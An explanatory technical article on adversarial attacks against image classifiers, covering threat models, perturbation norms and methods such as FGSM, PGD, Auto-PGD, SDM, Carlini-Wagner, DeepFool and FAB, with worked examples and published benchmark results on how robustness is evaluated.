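# Adversarial attack suites for image classifiers: how the attacks work, why they fail and how they are compared

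## What an attack suite tests and how its attacks differ

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which can mislabel a picture after a small, carefully chosen change that a person wouldn't notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing this. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and an algorithm that searches for one is called an attack. An attack suite is a set of these algorithms, usually packaged as a software library. Researchers run it against a classifier to measure robustness, which is how much alteration the classifier tolerates before its labels go wrong.

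Attacks search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, because adding random noise and counting the errors can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails.

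### The classifier and the attacker

The last layer of the network computes one number for each class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Many models then apply a function called softmax, which converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities, without changing the order of the classes. An attacker watches the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The classifier mislabels the image when the margin is below zero. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 2.9 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", the margin is 1.2.

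Whether an adversarial example counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker can see of the model. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. They point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An adversarial example that exceeds the size limit in the threat model may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim that the defence withstands changes within that limit.

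An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. The targeted attack can never be easier, because any example that succeeds for it also counts as an untargeted success. How much harder it is depends on the target. On MNIST images of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's most effective attack formula needed a mean change of 1.94 (in Euclidean length) to reach the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one and 6.03 for the hardest.

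Attacks also differ in how they pose the search. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, write down two problems for an image x with true label y:

- Fixed budget: maximise J(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that get a wrong label.

Here x′ is the altered image, ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, ε is the perturbation budget (the largest change the attacker may make), and J is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. Solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so each attack approximates the answer. A fixed-budget attack shows whether it succeeds at one ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest successful change it finds, which shows whether it succeeds at any ε. Dong and colleagues also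 get distances from fixed-budget attacks by rerunning them at different budgets to find the smallest that works.

### Measuring a change

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Attack papers usually scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. Image files store 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 8/255 means eight levels. The change itself is another list, δ, holding the difference at each position, and researchers measure its size in four ways. The ℓ0 measure counts the values that differ. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute differences, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the name has stuck.)

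The number of changed pixels depends on the counting convention. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change. In JSMA, an earlier sparse attack, each colour value counted separately, so a pixel with all three values changed counted as 3.

A budget in one norm does not translate into a budget in another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker could instead change a single value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

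These norms are a rough proxy for what a human eye would notice. Carlini and colleagues call threat models based on them highly limited, and say that robustness under them does not imply robustness against more realistic attackers. They think a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

### One classifier, four distances

A tiny example shows how much the choice of norm matters. Take an "image" of four values and a classifier whose margin is a linear function of them,

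margin = w·x + b, with w = (3, −2, 1, 0) and b = 0.2.

If every value of x is 0.5, the margin is 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the label is right. The attacker has to reduce the margin by 1.2. The table gives the smallest change that does this under each measure, and the size of that change under the other measures.

| Cheapest change under | Change to the four values | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
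| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.346 | **0.2** |
| ℓ2 | (−0.257, +0.171, −0.086, 0) | 3 | 0.514 | **0.321** | 0.257 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ0 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | **1** | **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each of these changes brings the margin to exactly zero, a tie, so a successful attack needs slightly more than the distance in bold.

The rows use the same model but measure the size of a change differently. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so an attacker who moves one value by 0.2 can move the others by 0.2 without increasing the distance, and the margin falls by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 per unit of distance. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the values, so the attacker changes only the value that lowers the margin fastest, at 3 per unit. Under ℓ2, the attacker does best by changing the values in proportion to their weights, which lowers the margin by √(9 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.74 per unit. Dividing the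 margin of 1.2 by 6, 3.74 and 3 gives the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, show that for a linear classifier the smallest ℓp change that alters the prediction is the margin divided by ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself. With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own distance, and the smallest of these is the change needed. The nearest class need not be the runner-up. For example, a class that trails by 1.5 with a slope (‖w‖q) of 10 is at distance 0.15, while one that trails by only 1.2 with a slope of 6 is at distance 0.2.

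*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives a geometric picture of the formula. The points where the margin is zero form a flat surface, and the distance is the radius at which a ball growing around x first touches it. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, which touches the surface at a corner, where every value has moved equally far, or along an edge if a weight is zero. An ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its points on the axes, where only one value has moved. The explicit formula in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) agrees with this picture, since each value moves by an amount proportional to |wᵢ| to the power q − 1. At q = 1, all values with a nonzero weight move equally, and as q grows, the change concentrates on the value with the largest weight.

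ℓ0 falls outside this rule, because it puts no limit on how far a value moves. Only the range from 0 to 1 does. From 0.5, the first value can lower the margin by at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, the second by 1.0, the third by 0.5 and the fourth not at all. So one altered value suffices here, and it has to be the first.

The pixel range can also change the minimum distance under the other norms. If b is 0.6, the margin becomes 1.6. The ℓ1 formula now gives 0.533, but the first value reaches its limit after moving 0.5, and the attacker must remove the last 0.1 of margin by moving the second value by 0.05. The true distance is therefore 0.55, and the ℓ0 count goes from one to two. If b is above 2, no valid image gets the wrong label. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), taking the pixel range into account raised the proven minimum distances by 20% on average.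 Some attacks build the range into the search. FAB, the minimum-norm attack of *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the nearest point on a flat surface within the allowed range. If no such point exists, it moves as close to the surface as the range permits.

Real images are easier to attack because they have so many values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an ℓ∞ change of ε can move a linear output by ε times the number of values times their average absolute weight. With 3,072 values and an average weight of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 moves the output by about 0.96. When they attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise does not do this, because its effects on the output mostly cancel.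 In the four-value example, if each value moves up or down by 0.21 at random, only one in eight of the sign patterns on the three values that matter flips the label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds these changes depends on their access to the model. A white-box attack can compute gradients through the target model. A gradient contains one slope per input value, which is the rate at which the margin or the loss changes as that value changes. In the example, the gradient of the margin is w, so a white-box attacker can find the change in one step.

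A score-based attack has access to the class scores but not the gradients, so it has to estimate the slopes by trial. If raising the first value by 0.1 moves the margin from 1.2 to 1.5, the slope is 3. Testing one value at a time takes five queries (uses of the model) for four values and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. A label-only attack, which Dong and colleagues call decision-based, gets even less information from each query because the label stays the same until the margin crosses zero. An attacker with no access at all can still use a transfer attack, which means running the attack on a surrogate, a different model trained for the same task, and trying the result on the target.

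The names for these levels are used inconsistently. "Black-box" can mean any of the last three, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper on language models that draws on the image literature, uses a scale of white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) avoids the labels, which seems safer, and lists what a defender might hide: the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, any randomness, and query access. It also holds that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model.

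Most evaluations assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. A model that withstands every possible white-box attack also withstands attackers with less access. But a particular gradient attack can fail on a model that a score-based attack breaks, which is one reason for a suite to include both kinds.

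Attacks also differ in the kind of change they may make to an image, which is independent of their access to the model. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget favours dense changes, in which many values change slightly. A pixel budget k, counted in ℓ0, gives sparse changes, in which a few pixels may change completely. Seven well-known attacks are classified below by access and kind of change.

| What the attacker can see of the target | Dense change | Sparse change |
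|---|---|---|
| Gradients | FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM | – |
| Class scores | SPSA, Square | OnePixel, Pixle |
| Label only | – | – |
| Nothing (attack computed on a surrogate) | MI-FGSM; also FGSM and PGD | – |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step using the sign of the gradient at each pixel. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step goes outside it. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients, and researchers use it mostly for transfer. SPSA estimates a gradient from scores at randomly chosen nearby points. Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It counts as a dense attack because its budget covers the whole image. OnePixel searches for a pixel to change and a new colour for it, and Pixle moves existing pixels to other places. Other attacks fill some of the gaps in the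 table. JSMA and SparseFool use gradients to make sparse changes, and the Boundary attack needs only labels.

### Bounds from above and from below

If an attacker who does not know w finds an ℓ∞ change of 0.25 that flips the label in the four-value example, this proves only that the true distance is at most 0.25. In fact, it is 0.2. An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, and if it fails it proves nothing, since a better attack might have succeeded.

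A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no change below a certain size can fool the classifier, whichever attack is used. Hein and Andriushchenko derive one from the margin and its slope. If the margin is 1.2 and its gradient provably has an ℓ1 norm of at most 8 everywhere within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, then the margin cannot reach zero at a distance of less than 1.2/8 = 0.15. For a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere and the certificate is exact. For a neural network, the slope is hard to bound over the whole region, and a loose bound certifies only a small distance.

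Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers report the share that survives the attacks they tried, which is an upper bound. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, attacks break 400 of those and a certificate proves 300 robust, the reported robust accuracy is 50% and the true figure is between 30% and 50%. The attack success rate, which Dong and colleagues count over the correctly labelled images only, would be 400 out of 900, or 44%. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds because, they argue, certificates often greatly understate robustness, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

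However, an upper bound from weak attacks can be almost useless. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, so the distilled networks had been about as fragile as ordinary ones.

### A ready-made suite

Torchattacks, a free library for the neural network toolkit PyTorch, is a typical suite. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes the early version, and PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists release 3.5.1. Every attack in the library takes a model, a batch of images and their labels, and returns altered images. The documentation has 37 entries, of which 35 are attacks, including all seven in the table above. The other two are baselines, one that returns the images unchanged and one that adds random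 noise.

According to PyPI's *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, the library's own guide, users can also aim many of the attacks at a random wrong label or at the model's least likely label, and can chain several attacks into one with a function called MultiAttack. They can run a transfer attack by saving the altered images and trying them on a second model. Input images must be on the 0-to-1 scale, and any further rescaling must happen inside the model. Otherwise an ε of 8/255 no longer means eight levels of brightness, and the attack tests a different threat model from the one the user reports.

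The catalogue is weighted heavily towards gradient attacks under ℓ∞. Only four of its 35 attacks measure changes in ℓ0, and none works from only the model's predicted labels. The guide shows how to wrap attacks from other libraries, such as Foolbox, so they run the same way.

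## Attacks that follow the model's own gradient

In the four-value example, one gradient was enough to find the best attack, because a linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere. A neural network's slopes change from point to point, even within the perturbation budget, so an attacker has to decide how far to move before measuring them again. Each measurement takes a forward pass, which computes the logits, and a backward pass through the layers, which computes how the loss changes with each input value.

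### One step: FGSM

Let g be the gradient of the loss J at the image x. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues adds ε · sign(g) to the image, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε‖g‖₁ and requires one forward and one backward pass. The step uses only the sign of each slope, so a pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step that most increases the linear approximation is ε · g/‖g‖₂ instead.

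In the four-value example, the loss rises as the margin falls, so the loss gradient points in the opposite direction to w = (3, −2, 1, 0) and its signs are (−, +, −, 0). With ε = 0.15, FGSM lowers the margin from 1.2 to 1.2 − 6 × 0.15 = 0.3 and fails, as would any other attack with that budget. With ε = 0.21, the margin drops to −0.06 and the model predicts the wrong label. FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model, so no other change of the same ℓ∞ size lowers the margin further.

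The fast gradient sign method also works on many models that are not linear. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a maxout neural network to 89.4%. The network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%.

A single-step attack makes poor use of a larger budget. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a classifier on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. An FGSM step of two brightness levels halved the accuracy. Raising the budget to 32 levels barely lowered it further, and accuracy approached zero only near 128 levels, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

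A curved margin can produce this kind of failure. Suppose that an attacker can change an image only along one line, by an amount t between −0.4 and 0.4, and that the margin is

m(t) = 0.2 − 2t + 4t².

The slope at t = 0 is −2, so FGSM moves to t = 0.4, where the margin is 0.04 and the label is still correct. This step skips the values of t between about 0.14 and 0.36, all of which give a wrong label.

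Researchers disagree about how close to linear real networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks whose output consists of many linear pieces. An image and its FGSM example lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which the paper takes as a refutation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. The gradient therefore helps an attacker choose which direction to move the image in, but it predicts poorly how far the image must move.

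### Many steps: BIM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and measure the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. If ε is 8 levels, a value that starts at 250 must end between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed values by one level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. On the curved margin, a first step of 0.1 reaches t = 0.1, where the margin is 0.04. A second reaches t = 0.2, where the margin is −0.04, so the attack succeeds.

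Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure in a more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project, which means going to the nearest permitted point.
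5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. If the label is still right, restart from another random point, as often as the evaluator allows.

Under ℓ∞, the projection is the clipping that BIM does. Under ℓ2, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to length 1, and the projection shrinks any change longer than the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.5, it multiplies a change of length 0.8 by 0.625.

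If the step size is too small, the attack cannot get far enough. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, which is enough to get from the original image to the edge of the region, but not from one edge to the other. If the step size is too large, the attack can go back and forth indefinitely. On the curved margin, a step of 0.4 from t = 0 leads to 0.4, where the slope has reversed, and the next step leads back to 0. The margin then alternates between 0.2 and 0.04 however many steps the attack takes.

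Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to attack networks and to defend them. Their defense, adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples made against it. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network under attacks of increasing effort, all with ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
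| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

All five figures are upper bounds on the robust accuracy of one network, and the FGSM figure is too high by at least six points. The choice of attack would hardly have mattered on a network with ordinary training, because FGSM alone cut such a network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Weak attacks overestimate robustness most on the models that are hardest to break. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

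It is less clear how much restarts contribute. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better points than PGD.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), restarts mattered much more than extra steps. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The drop is consistent with the finding that losses cluster, because a slightly higher loss is enough to flip the label of an image whose margin ends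 just above zero.

Comparing two models may require fewer restarts than measuring the robustness of one. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models that use one of two kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs different parts of its input. Using three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate against both kinds but did not change the outcome of the comparison.

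### Which loss to follow

PGD can maximize any loss that rises as the classifier gets closer to predicting the wrong class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares three such losses. Here z denotes the logits, y the true class and p the softmax probabilities.

- Cross-entropy: −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
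- Margin loss: −(z_y − max zᵢ), where the maximum is over the wrong classes
- Difference of logits ratio (DLR): −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits

Most early attacks used cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Carlini and Wagner popularized the margin loss, which is the negative of the margin. Croce and Hein proposed DLR.

When a model is very confident in the true class, the computer may round the gradient of cross-entropy to exactly zero. The loss has slope p_y − 1 with respect to the true class's logit and pᵢ with respect to each wrong class's logit, and all these slopes approach zero as p_y approaches 1. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they still work when it is small, but not when it is rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵,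 or roughly e⁻¹⁰³.

The table shows what happens to one image when a defender multiplies all of the model's logits by 20 and then by 100. There are three classes, with the true one listed first. The multiplication does not change the label the model assigns to any image.

| Logits | Slopes of cross-entropy (32-bit) | Slopes of margin loss | Value of DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0, −1.1 | −0.307, 0.231, 0.077 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.5 |
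| 22, 0, −22 | 0, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | −1, 1, 0 | −0.5 |
| 110, 0, −110 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.5 |

With a logit gap of 110, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which the computer stores as 0, and the true class's probability becomes exactly 1. Every slope of the cross-entropy is then zero, so PGD leaves the image at its starting point and the model looks robust. With a gap of 22, the attack still raises the runner-up's logit, but the slope that would lower the true class's logit is zero.

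Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the margin loss's slopes with respect to the logits, so its gradient with respect to the pixels becomes 100 times larger. This makes no difference to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. The DLR loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels stay the same at every image, because the multiplication changes the loss's numerator and denominator by the same factor.

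Defensive distillation failed in this way. Its training divides the logits by a constant, which Carlini and Wagner set to 100, and the finished network runs without the division. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. Logits that large made most cross-entropy gradients round to zero. Dividing the logits by 100 again made an older attack work, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Croce and Hein found the same rounding in a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD became much more effective once they divided the logits. These are simple cases of gradient masking, in which a defence hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them.

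DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. A targeted version needs a different denominator because, if the target were the third-ranked class, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) deals with PGD's other weak point, the fixed step size. The user sets only the number of steps, and the attack adjusts the step size η as it goes. It begins with η = 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted region. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step, which leads to a point u, and then combines that move with the previous one:

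xₖ₊₁ = Project(xₖ + 0.75(u − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The last term is momentum, which steadies the search while the steps are large. MI-FGSM uses momentum mainly to make its examples transfer. On the curved margin, with ε = 0.4 and η = 0.8, plain PGD alternates between 0.4 and −0.4 forever. APGD also moves to 0.4 first. A PGD step from there would lead to −0.4, but APGD's combined move ends at 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. The next update ends at 0.15, where the margin is −0.01 and the label is wrong.

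At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves η if either of two things has happened:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size η, APGD returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. With ε = 8 levels, halving η at all eight checkpoints shrinks the step from 16 levels to 1/16 of a level. APGD explores the region during the long first interval and refines the result during the short later ones. Because the checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a complete 100-step run. The loss rises more slowly in the longer run but ends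 higher.

Croce and Hein tested the losses and the step rule together on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at each of three step sizes. The table shows the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the PGD version that was most often the strongest, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
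|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The loss made more difference than the step rule. On average, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss gained PGD 4.4 points, while replacing PGD with APGD gained between 0.8 and 1.9. On individual models, however, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss hardly mattered under ℓ2.

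With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the other 11 had masked gradients, and on those PGD did best with a very large fixed step of 2ε.

### A different objective: SDM

Cross-entropy has another flaw. It depends only on the probability of the true class, while the predicted label depends on whether a wrong class has a higher probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and the best wrong class 20.24%, so the attack has failed, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true class has 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded, but the loss is only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would rank the first version higher.

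Such cases are uncommon but not negligible. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images that the Carlini-Wagner attack broke. PGD's failed examples had a higher average cross-entropy than the successful ones.

SDM, short for sequential difference maximization, tries to maximise the difference between the best wrong class's probability and the true class's. It does this in stages, each of which starts where the last one ended. The first stage only lowers the true class's probability P_y. In stage n, from the second to the fifth, the loss (while the label is still right) is

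−(P_y − P_w) / (P_w − P₍ₙ₎),

where P_w is the probability of the best wrong class and P₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest probability. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the second stage P_w and P₍₂₎ are the same number, so the loss is just the difference in probability, multiplied by a constant. From the third stage on, the attack can also raise the loss by pushing down a lower-ranked class, which leaves more probability for the best wrong one. After the fifth stage the whole cycle can begin again. A 500-step run consists of four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

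The formula resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits, so the rounding problem returns. With a logit gap of 110, the gradients of SDM's losses are all zero too.

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on two network architectures, three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet) and four kinds of adversarial training. Each attack ran for 500 steps with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and APGD divided its steps into 10 starts of 50. SDM's success rate was 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points higher than APGD's, depending on the architecture and dataset.

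Much of this gain may come from the loss function. Liu and colleagues do not state which loss APGD used, but its results closely follow those of cross-entropy PGD. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network (ResNet-34), the average success rate was 50.1% for APGD, 52.5% for a margin-based Carlini-Wagner attack limited to the same budget, and 54.3% for SDM. SDM therefore led APGD by 4.2 points but Carlini-Wagner by only 1.8. Its lead over APGD also varied, from 1.5 points against plain adversarial training to about 5 against each of the three newer variants.

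Other results in the paper also suggest that SDM is a real but modest improvement over APGD. AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR, beat SDM by 0.25 points on average, though SDM needed only 15–20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues also tuned SDM's numbers of cycles, stages and steps on some of the models used in the comparison. On six ImageNet models, SDM's average lead over APGD was 1.24 points. The lead disappeared at large perturbation budgets. With ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. A fairer test would compare SDM with APGD using DLR.

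### The smallest change: Carlini-Wagner

A minimum-norm attack has a harder problem. A fixed-budget attack can return to the permitted region by projection, but no simple projection leads to the nearest image with a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues got around this in the first attack on neural networks by adding a penalty for failure to the size of the change, and Carlini and Wagner improved on the idea. For an untargeted ℓ2 attack they minimise

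‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin, 0),

where c sets how much the penalty weighs.

In the four-value example, with its margin of 1.2, the minimum can be worked out by hand. While the label is still correct, the best change is δ = −(c/2)w, which reduces the margin to 1.2 − 7c. With c = 0.1 the margin is still 0.5, so the attack fails. When c is 0.171 or more, the minimum lies on the boundary, at the true ℓ2 distance of 0.321.

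On a neural network, too large a value of c also makes the attack worse, because the search moves too quickly towards a wrong label and ends further from the original image than necessary. The best value also varies between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST alone. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works on each image. When they compared penalties, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

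That comparison covered seven penalties, and the results again depended on the loss. With random target classes on MNIST, the difference of logits always succeeded and gave the mean change of 3.47 mentioned earlier. The same difference computed from softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its mean change was 4.35. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the gradient of cross-entropy, which is about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large for the rest of it.

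To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searches over v, which can take any value. This avoids a problem with the simpler method of clipping inside the loss, where the loss has zero gradient for a pixel pushed out of range, so the search might never bring it back. The setting κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount.

The ℓ∞ version needs a different size term because the ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change. While the search reduces that change, another can grow past it, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which they lower by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

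### DeepFool and FAB

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) avoids the penalty by using the distance formula for linear classifiers. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it moves to the boundary of the closest wrong class.

On the curved margin, the slope at t = 0 is −2 and the margin is 0.2, so the first step goes to t = 0.1. The next two steps reach 0.1333 and 0.1381. The true boundary is at 0.1382, and the steps get closer to it without crossing. DeepFool therefore multiplies its final change by 1.02, which moves the point from 0.1381 to 0.1409, where the label is wrong.

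DeepFool took about a second per image on one CIFAR-10 network, where Szegedy and colleagues' attack took more than 50 seconds, and it found slightly smaller changes. But it stops the first time it crosses the decision boundary, and nothing in its steps favours a crossing close to the original image. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's mean ℓ2 change was 0.85, against 0.17 for their own attack with the easiest target class. They report that their ℓ2 attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

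FAB keeps DeepFool's linear boundary and adds a pull towards the original image. As *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes it, each step finds two points on the approximate boundary, the one nearest the current point and the one nearest the original image, and goes to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the second point is

α = d / (d + d₀),

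up to a set maximum, where d and d₀ are the distances of the current point and the original image from the boundary. If d is 0.02 and d₀ is 0.3, the weight is about 0.06. It is small here because the linear approximation is most reliable near the current point. The attack also goes slightly further than the average, to make a crossing more likely.

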